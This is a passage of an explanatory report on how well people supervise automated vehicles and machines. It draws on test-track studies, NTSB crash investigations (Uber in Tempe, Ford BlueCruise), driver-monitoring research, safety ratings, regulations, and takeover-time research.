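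These experiments varied how much the automation did, whereas the valley depends on how often it fails. A more recent experiment has the same limitation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation found aircraft on course to pass too close together and moved one of them. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student had to judge the danger and act. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts.

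Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they didn't miss significantly more of them. Such a delay should count towards the supervisor's miss rate if it leaves too little time to act. A 12-second delay could cause a crash in a car, but an air traffic controller may have minutes to spare.

The automation failed about once every 15 minutes, which is often enough to keep most people alert, so the experiment tells us little about supervising a machine that fails once a month. It does show that a single miss rate for "the supervisor" hides a good deal of variation, even within one person over an afternoon. When students reported a workload one point above their own usual level on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. Greater trust went with better performance, although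 the same research group had earlier found that it made people slower.

### Drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Trent Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses two of them in detail. In those two, 76 people sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while someone in the back seat secretly controlled it. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour without incident. Then the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

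From 70 km/h, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres. That left a driver roughly 1.7 seconds to start braking. The driver could also steer round the object, which had been briefly visible from a crest some 200 metres away. The researchers had told all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and had mentioned objects in the lane as something the car might not handle. Sixty of the drivers had classroom training. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

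Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, according to figures that Ljung Aust (2020) presented for Volvo in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*. That is a crash rate of 28%, and with so few drivers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues found that some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel throughout changed neither how many crashed nor how quickly they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed.

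To correct a failure, the supervisor must see the danger, realise that the machine won't deal with it, and act in time. Someone who manages each step 95% of the time fails to correct about one failure in seven, since 0.95³ is about 0.86. A camera that checks where the driver is looking can help only with the first step.

The 28% may not apply directly to public roads, because drivers on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm. They also rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit something could easily conclude that they must have trusted the car. Attention played some part too, since 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour. The result covers only a first failure after 30 minutes. Drivers whose cars have worked perfectly for six months might do worse, or they might have learned by then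 what the cars can't do.

Later driving studies mostly found the same pattern but don't cover the rest of the curve. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers began to respond to hazards later when the car was steering itself, and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers acted in anticipation when driving manually. Evidence on attention is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, while others did not.

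### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car and its safety driver did.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

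The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases and relied on the safety driver to respond. The car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards it 34% of the time. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, so a supervisor could have corrected the car's failure.

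The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had in effect worsened both factors in the formula. Its system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

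About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining person had to watch the road and also record events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the safety drivers. Managers seldom checked the recordings, yet in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones, which suggests the Tempe driver was not an exception. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and her record was clean.

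The investigators cite research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, and they call the driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency. It is less clear that Uber's cars were in the valley. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay that defends testing on public roads, repeats a reported figure of one intervention every 13 miles for Uber. By Koopman and Osyk's argument, a supervisor should be fairly alert at that rate. Perhaps most of these interventions were minor, and safety drivers learned from them that nothing serious ever happened. Or perhaps a phone can distract people whatever the failure rate.

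One detail of the trip supports the idea that the kind of failure matters. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned the safety driver that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. She missed the failure that led to the crash, which came without a warning.

### The case for trained safety drivers

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts that road testing puts the public at risk and considers how great that risk is. It compares the safety driver to a driving instructor who sits beside a teenager and has a second brake pedal. Society tolerates learner drivers on real roads, and lessons from one test car improve the whole fleet. A company can measure how often its car needs help and how often its crews miss a dangerous event, then combine the two to estimate whether testing is riskier than ordinary driving.

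According to the essay, ordinary human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, while Google's self-driving project once reported needing help every 80,000 miles. If every missed intervention led to such a crash, Google's crews could miss up to 16% of interventions and still match an ordinary driver. Uber's crews, at 13 miles per intervention, could miss only about one in 38,000. This calculation overstates how reliable Uber's crews had to be, because many interventions merely correct awkward driving. Still, a developer with an immature car needs either extraordinarily good supervisors or evidence that most of its interventions weren't preventing crashes.

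The essay's best argument is for having a second person in the car, who can watch the software, shout a warning and give the driver a few seconds' rest. Company also makes the work less boring. If each person independently missed 10% of failures, both would miss only 1%. Real crews won't do that well, because the second person spends much of the time looking at a screen and may assume that the driver is watching. Still, Uber plausibly lost a good deal of protection when it removed the second person, and it went back to two-person crews after the crash.

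The essay also argues that the car's errors and the safety driver's are mostly independent, or even tend to happen at different times, because people pay more attention in the complicated situations where a car is likely to fail. That may be true at a busy junction, but in Tempe the car failed on a fairly quiet stretch of road that the safety driver knew well.

The essay cites cruise control as a machine that is safe because it is limited, since it needs the driver so often that people rarely forget to brake. It concedes that there may be a "valley of danger" between cruise control and a car good enough not to need supervision. Both sides therefore agree that risk probably rises and then falls as the machine becomes more capable, but they disagree about whether selection, training and a second observer can keep the peak risk low enough.

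Uber's record gives some support to each side. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode in the roughly 18 months before the fatal crash. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and a passing pedestrian vandalised it in two. The Uber car hit something in only two. It clipped a bent post in one, and in the other the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The basic formula leaves out mishaps of this second kind.

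These are mostly the minor collisions that any city car suffers, but the count is hard to judge without the distance driven. The death is harder to reconcile with the claim of ordinary risk. The essay estimates that human drivers kill one pedestrian every 600 million miles. A fleet that safe would have about a one in 60 chance of killing a pedestrian in 10 million miles, and no test fleet had driven that far by March 2018. City streets at night are more dangerous than the average road, so the odds were probably less extreme. One death can't establish a rate, but it would be odd to count it as evidence that the system was working.

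### Data that would decide between them

To settle the dispute, developers would have to publish, for each version of their software, how far the car drives between dangerous failures and what share of those failures its safety drivers miss. Dividing the distance by the share gives the distance between mishaps. If a new version doubles the distance between failures, supervised driving becomes safer if the miss rate rises by half, but more dangerous if it triples.

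Counting interventions is not enough, because an inattentive supervisor intervenes less often, which makes the car look better. Engineers would have to search the recordings for uncorrected failures that happened to end harmlessly, and replay each intervention in simulation to see whether the car would have hit anything. They could then compare crash rates for cars with one safety driver, cars with two, and human drivers on the same streets to see how much the second safety driver helps.

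The more reliable the machine, the longer it takes to observe enough missed failures to estimate how often a supervisor misses them. With the invented figures in the table, a developer whose car fails every 10,000 km would see ten missed failures in 500,000 km. At one failure per million kilometres, seeing ten would take 20 million km. (Proving the machine's own failure rate is a separate and larger problem.) Each missed failure is also a mishap, so developers should collect no more of this data than necessary.

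Developers could instead stage failures on a test track or in a simulator. But a supervisor who meets a staged failure every day will look more alert than supervisors on the road, where the machine rarely fails. Experimenters can avoid this by surprising each person only once, after a long uneventful period, as Victor and colleagues did. They then need about 200 people in each group to distinguish reliably between a miss rate of 10% and one of 20%.

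An operator who has none of these data can still work backwards from the risk they would accept. If the farmer will accept at most one collision in 10,000 hours, and her tractor heads for an obstacle once every 200 hours, she needs to catch 49 obstacles out of 50. In the 20 seconds she takes to read a message, the tractor travels 56 metres with nobody watching. She would need to be very sure of what is in her field to believe that she could read messages regularly and still catch that many.

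## Keeping the supervisor attentive

The farmer could fit a camera in the cab that beeps whenever she looks away from the field ahead for more than five seconds. The tractor covers only 14 metres in that time. But if a glance at the field resets the timer, she will soon learn to look up every four seconds and read her messages in between. The camera would also beep when she turns round to check the seed drill, which is part of her job.

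Driver monitoring systems in cars have much the same problems. They use sensors to infer whether the driver is supervising, and warn the driver or slow the car if the driver seems inattentive. No sensor on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so each system measures something easier, usually force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes. Other countermeasures change the supervisor's job, for example by adding a second person or shortening the shift.

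### Steering-wheel sensors

A torque sensor detects the slight turning force that a hand applies to the wheel. If it detects none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold or nudge the wheel.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports how people adapted to such a system. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Level 2 system, Autopilot, then relied on a torque sensor, not the cabin camera. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the cars issued 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

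The sensor sometimes missed hands that were on the wheel and sometimes mistook other parts of the body for hands. In about half of the mildest reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but not turning it. Drivers also silenced 126 reminders with a knee or some other part of the body. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people have also defeated torque sensors with purpose-made devices.

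The Volvo test-track experiments showed that even a real hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, published by IIHS, the institute's president, David Harkey, says that people who are taught that attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

### Eye and head tracking

A camera facing the driver can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on pre-mapped motorways, depends heavily on such a camera. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed its weaknesses, which the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes in detail.

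The Ford system issued an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds, watching the road 4% of the time without ever triggering an alert.

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) towards a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Neither he nor the car braked, and the Honda's driver died.

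He had received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, the second eight seconds before the crash, when he was still about 270 metres from the Honda. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for between 14 and 20 of those 30 seconds. A system that added up his glances away could have detected the pattern, but this one reset to zero each time he looked up.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The camera recorded her looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators asked another driver in the same model to look at a phone held in that position, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera sat on the steering column and faced the driver, so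 it could not detect anything between the wheel and the glass. Ford had also not designed the system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

Even if engineers fixed both weaknesses, they would still not be measuring attention. A perfect eye tracker would have judged that the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the object were attentive. Looking away can also be part of supervising, as when a driver checks a mirror or a farmer checks her drill. Gaze is therefore poor evidence that someone is supervising, although a long absence of it is quite good evidence that they are not.

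After the crashes, the NTSB asked Ford to detect short distractions that accumulate over time, to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and to time its alerts so that drivers look away for less time. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This doesn't answer the criticism, which was that the timer was badly designed, not that it had malfunctioned.

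### Escalating alerts and lockouts

Most systems begin with a mild alert, to avoid annoying or startling the driver, and add sounds or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. The cars that Mueller and colleagues studied first showed a message and a flashing light, then sounded one tone, then two. Finally, they sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

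Drivers learned this sequence within weeks. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of mild alerts per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of alerts that escalated further fell by 64%. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended, and they spent more of the time around mild alerts looking away from the road and doing other things. The alerts seem to have shortened the longest lapses, but they also taught drivers how long a lapse could last without consequence.

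The mild alert also had the drawback of appearing on the central screen. While it was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%. An alert meant to direct drivers' attention to the road should not require them to look away from it to read a message.

Lockouts are meant for drivers who ignore alerts. Mueller and colleagues expected few or none, but counted 16, nine in the first week and one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly shows one person learning, though Mueller and colleagues may be right to conclude that lockouts are an effective deterrent. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may not have understood the message, or they may have hoped it wasn't serious.

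Whether a lockout is fair also depends on how accurate the sensor is. In eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands, a hand was on the wheel when the alerts began. A driver who misses half a minute of increasingly loud alerts has probably stopped supervising, but a driver who thinks the lockout was a mistake may look for a way round the sensor.

### A month with partial automation

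The Tesla study mainly examined the moments around alerts. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, measured distraction over whole motorway trips. They lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, used a torque sensor. The researchers recorded how much of the time drivers were handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming themselves or doing something similar. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so they analysed three groups separately:

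| Group | Distracted, driving manually (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) | Distracted, using Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) | Hours with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B seem to have started out careful and become complacent within a month, as their distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled. But the later figures are based on one hour of driving in group A and about 36 minutes in group B, so a single long distraction, such as eating breakfast, could change them considerably.

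Group C, which provided far more data, showed a different pattern. Its members were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They drove more, used the automation more, and had received training that emphasised its benefits, whereas the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Any of these differences, or the new software, could explain the result. Drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, and may have preferred easy stretches of road, where they would have been tempted to eat or use the phone anyway.

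IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The small samples matter here because this figure came from an earlier analysis of the ten drivers in group A. In the later analysis, their hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks came to 6.2% of one hour, or less than four minutes.

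The two studies show only that people do more things other than driving when a car steers itself, either at once or after a few weeks, and that reminders based on the steering wheel don't prevent this. Neither study shows what happens after six months, or with the cameras that many newer cars have.

### Ratings and rules

IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in March 2024, and it wants cars to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands. According to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), a car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. It should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow within 20 seconds, and must begin to slow within 35. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated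 one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

These limits are generous. At 110 km/h a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. They make sense as a last safeguard when a driver has fallen ill or is deliberately misusing the system, but they do little to protect a driver who looks down at the wrong moment.

Ford's results show how much a driver-monitoring rating depends on which behaviours are tested. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* rates BlueCruise in the 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal crashes, as acceptable for driver monitoring and good for attention reminders. No other carmaker's system did better on monitoring. IIHS covered the camera, hid the driver's face and had drivers look down or hold a phone-sized block of foam. Ford's systems did not detect the block but responded promptly to most of the rest. The tests did not include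 a driver who looks away but keeps glancing back at the road. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, does require cars to detect repeated short glances away to earn its top ratings.

The United States has no binding performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB says one is urgently needed. Many other countries apply UN Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024 and covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road within five seconds of the driver looking away, then escalate the warnings, and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. After repeated or prolonged inattention, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the drive. The original version also required hands on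 the wheel, but later amendments made hands-free driving possible on motorways. When the driver's hands are free, gaze is the main evidence of attention. Ford's timer also ran for five seconds, so such a limit protects people only if a momentary glance cannot reset it.

Tesla has become more tolerant of drivers using phones. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version of the company's supervised Full Self-Driving software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. A lapse in attention is usually less dangerous on an empty road than in a busy street, so there is some logic in this. But the driver is there for the failures that the software does not predict, and the same software would determine when the driver can safely stop looking for them. Texting at the wheel also remains illegal in most US states.

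### Changing the supervisor's job

Carmakers mostly respond to inattention after it has begun. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, looked for ways to prevent it. They sorted the recommendations of 34 publications, from fields including aviation, power plants and drones, into six areas:

| Approach | Example | Share of publications |
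|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Don't sell Level 2 systems | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the time or scope of supervision | Return control to the human at intervals | Around 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Let the automation work unnoticed behind a human who is driving | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Award points for good supervision | Around 50% |
| Support the supervisor's understanding | Show clearly what the machine is doing | Around 70% or more |
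| Use the surroundings and the task | Show how the car's limits relate to the traffic ahead | Around 70% or more |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a publication could fall into several areas. They measure how often researchers recommend something, not how well it works. The sorting was also rough, since three raters working independently agreed on the main area for only six of the 34 publications. Only two of the publications were about cars.

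Avoiding the supervisory role altogether looks neglected largely because Cabrall and colleagues searched for ways of *keeping* attention in supervisory control, and someone who thinks the job should not exist is unlikely to write about how to do it better. The lack of work on changing how the role feels may be a real gap. One such proposal is to make the car seem less capable than it is, so that drivers take more care. Carmakers have a commercial reason to dislike the idea, and Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that it may be an unethical deception.

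**Scheduled manual control** makes the operator take over at intervals, whether or not the machine needs help. This keeps the operator in practice and breaks up the monotony. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people monitored automation better after a period of manual control. In a 1995 experiment, people who switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds performed better with shorter cycles, but only by working harder. In a 2014 driving simulator study, drivers controlled the car better after a handover on a fixed schedule than after one triggered by their looking away from the road. This is a problem for designers because the drivers who most need to be brought back are the ones who have looked away. Each scheduled handover is also another chance for something to go wrong.

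**Two-person crews** protect against one person's lapse, as long as both people don't relax at the same time. IIHS puts a second employee in the passenger seat when it tests these systems on public roads. It is unclear how many more failures two people catch in practice than one would. Most private owners can't afford a second trained person, and an ordinary passenger has no training and may well be asleep.

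**Shorter shifts** are a response to the old finding that people detect less the longer they watch. Cabrall and colleagues suggest time limits for Level 2 supervision, similar to the rest reminders in many cars. A limit is simple to build and hard for drivers to evade, but they cite no trial that measures its effect on drivers. It would also have to be very short to prevent some crashes, such as the one in San Antonio, which happened in the 26th minute of the drive.

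### Is constant supervision workable?

Some researchers think that no monitoring system, however good, can make the supervisor's role workable, because people cannot do the job well for long. Cabrall and colleagues quote a 2018 study by Victoria Banks and others, who watched people use Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. Banks and her co-authors concluded that the only viable roles for the human are to drive or to have no involvement in driving at all.

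The industry has moved towards automation that needs constant supervision, including Ford, which Cabrall and colleagues had named as a company that planned to skip it. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford now plans a version that handles motorway interchanges and merges under supervision.

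Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Ford's argument depends mostly on that condition. Ford also points to the distance covered and the small number of reported crashes, but it learned about the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It therefore can't be confident that it has counted every fatal crash.

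Koopman makes a better case for supervised automation because he accepts the critics' main premise that people supervise machines badly. He argues that if a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs, nobody will be ready to brake at the thousandth. He still thinks Level 2 can be made safe if the system actively manages the driver's attention, drives more cautiously while the driver is distracted, does not run outside its operating domain, and fails only in ways that an ordinary person can correct.

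Jacobs reports that above 62 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary objects, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for bridges and road signs. Automatic emergency braking remained as a backup, but the NTSB found that both crashes were probably beyond its abilities. At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in the five seconds that the monitor allowed. A permitted lapse could therefore use up most or all of the time a driver might have to react to an object that the cruise control was known to ignore.

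That comparison can be used to decide between the two positions for a particular machine. Constant supervision is workable if the longest lapse the monitor allows, plus the person's response time, is shorter than the time between the first visible sign of a failure and the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. A tractor at 10 km/h in an open field could meet this condition, as could a car in a slow traffic jam. A hands-free car at motorway speed often cannot, so the critics have the stronger argument for such cars so far.

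### A checklist for judging a monitoring system

1. **What does it measure?** Gaze and hands together are better than either alone, and neither shows that the supervisor has understood the danger.
2. **How far does the machine travel before the first alert?** Compare that distance, plus the distance covered while the supervisor responds, with how far away a hazard is likely to become visible.
3. **Does it add up short lapses?** Look away repeatedly for just under the limit, on a test track, and see whether it objects.
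4. **How easily can someone satisfy it without supervising?** Try a knee, a weight on the wheel, sunglasses and a phone held in front of the road.
5. **Where does the alert send the eyes?** A sound or vibration is better than a message on a side screen.
6. **What happens if nobody responds?** The machine should move to its safe fallback, call for help if necessary, and stay locked for the rest of the trip.
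7. **Who has tested it on experienced users?** Ask how many real hazards they missed after months of ordinary use. A falling number of alerts may only mean that they have learned the timer.

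## Giving control back to the human in time

A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road and read or watch a film, so the car has to get the driver back in control before it meets something it can't handle. Engineers call this transfer of control a takeover. The takeover time runs from the machine's request to the human's first deliberate control input, and the time budget runs from the same request to the moment when the machine can no longer handle the situation. If the takeover time is longer than the budget, the outcome depends on whether the machine has a safe fallback.

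The farmer hardly has this problem, because her tractor can sound a buzzer, stop, and wait for her as long as necessary.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h while its driver answers emails, and roadworks ahead have replaced the lane markings with cones. A successful takeover has six steps:

1. The car detects that it is approaching a limit.
2. It asks the driver to take over, using a light and a sound or vibration.
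3. The driver stops typing, puts down the phone and looks up.
4. The driver works out which lane the car is in, what the surrounding traffic is doing, and why the car wants help.
5. The driver steers or brakes.
6. The driver settles the car at a suitable speed and position.

The steps can overlap, and a driver's hands may reach the wheel well before the driver understands the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that researchers disagree about when the takeover time ends. Some end it when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues end it at the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They prefer this definition partly because the time drivers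 need to put their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

Neither definition covers the last step. A shorter takeover time is not always better, because a driver who swerves after two seconds has a shorter time than one who checks the mirror first.

### Who can start a transfer

Either the driver or the car can start a transfer of control, but the rules differ for each. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems on motorways. Under it, the car may begin to drive itself only after a deliberate action by the driver. The driver can take back control at any time, with a few exceptions for emergencies. The car may prompt the driver to take over, but it must keep driving until the driver does so or it has brought itself to a stop.

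A transfer has to be explicit because a car will drift if the driver and the machine each leave the steering to the other. A driver may also lean on the wheel by accident, for example while reaching for a bag, so the regulation requires a steering input to exceed a certain force and duration before it overrides the car. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver appears attentive. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows but keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. The off switch must have some protection against accidental presses, such as requiring a double press, and when the driver uses it, the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering.

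When the system switches off, it must not automatically switch to a lower level of continuous assistance. Otherwise, a driver might take the wheel believing that the car was still managing its speed. The car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on.

The same need for an explicit exchange applies to an operator who takes over from a distance, with the delay of the link added.

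### How long people take

Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others that covered 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 715 metres in 19.79.

People seem to take over faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported, and they warn that simulator results may not match those from real cars. But the difference may come from the drivers. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, whereas many experimenters give their participants something else to do. The road average is therefore a poor guide for designing a car whose driver may be absorbed in a film.

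Liang and colleagues identified 23 factors that affect takeover time, and the driver's other activity is only one of them. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and others, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone raised this only to 2.76 and 3.66 seconds, and older drivers did about as well as younger ones. The form of the request mattered a little in a 2019 experiment by Yoon and others. People talking on the phone responded to a visual request in 2.56 seconds and to a visual request with vibration in 2.15 seconds, a difference of about 15 metres of travel at 130 km/h.

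In a driving simulator study, *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) also found that the scene affected how people controlled the car more than secondary tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene did. But the secondary tasks were conversation and a memory exercise, which leave the eyes free, so the result doesn't show that a driver can safely watch a film.

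### Why the average is the wrong target

Typically, most people take back control fairly quickly, but some take much longer than average, and a car has to allow enough time for them too.

Among the studies that Liang and colleagues list is a 2018 experiment by Li and others, in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for data with a long tail on one side, the number still waiting to act would fall like this:

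| Time since the request | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the mean) | 156 m | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 253 m | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 1% |

If a car gave these drivers only their average takeover time, 42% of them would not have acted before the car reached its limit. Many of the others would have first acted with hardly any time left to finish the manoeuvre. Even with seven seconds, about one driver in 12 would not have acted.

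The true shape of the tail may differ, and these drivers might have hurried if the situation had been urgent. People adjust to the time they have. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and others, drivers took over in 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds to do so and in 3.08 when they had 15. A designer therefore can't assume that takeover times measured under one time limit will stay the same under another. But the adjustment was modest, since drivers given five times as long took only about 50% longer.

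### Setting the time budget

Researchers have often tested a time budget of seven seconds for distracted drivers to take back control. Liang and colleagues cite two research groups that doubted this was enough, one because drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation and the other because it might not suit most drivers on real roads. The recommended time budgets in the studies they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds.

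No single number of seconds is likely to suit every case. Another study found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Researchers also measure success differently. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, and no agreed standard. A driver who brakes hard stays far from the obstacle but jolts the passengers, so the same takeover can succeed on one measure and fail on another.

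Liang and colleagues propose that the car should work out a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict how long this driver will need to take back control in this traffic, using its external sensors, cabin sensors and possibly a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. It would then add a buffer to allow for errors in the prediction and give the driver time to complete the manoeuvre without panicking.

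The buffer was estimated by subtracting the typical takeover time in each study from the time budget recommended there. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, which gives a budget of 8.65 seconds. Drivers probably need longer than this. In eight of the ten studies behind the estimate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the figure partly reflects the limited range of budgets tested.

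An experiment that Liang and colleagues cite found that drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions within the limit the researchers had set. Suppose the car correctly predicts the older readers' average takeover time of 4.33 seconds and adds a six-second buffer. Under the same log-normal assumption, about 13% of these readers would still have less than four seconds after taking over.

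Liang and colleagues argue that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the time a driver needs to take over, then peak and slowly decline. Drivers who hear a request long before they see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Early requests also cut short the time the car could have driven itself.

The rising side of the curve has good support, but the falling side is much less certain. Liang and colleagues proposed the curve qualitatively and did not fit it to data. Their "outcome" combines safety with comfort and the driver's experience, and they expect safety itself to stay high when the time budget is too long. One study found that older people preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds. If safety were the only aim, the curve might level off instead of falling.

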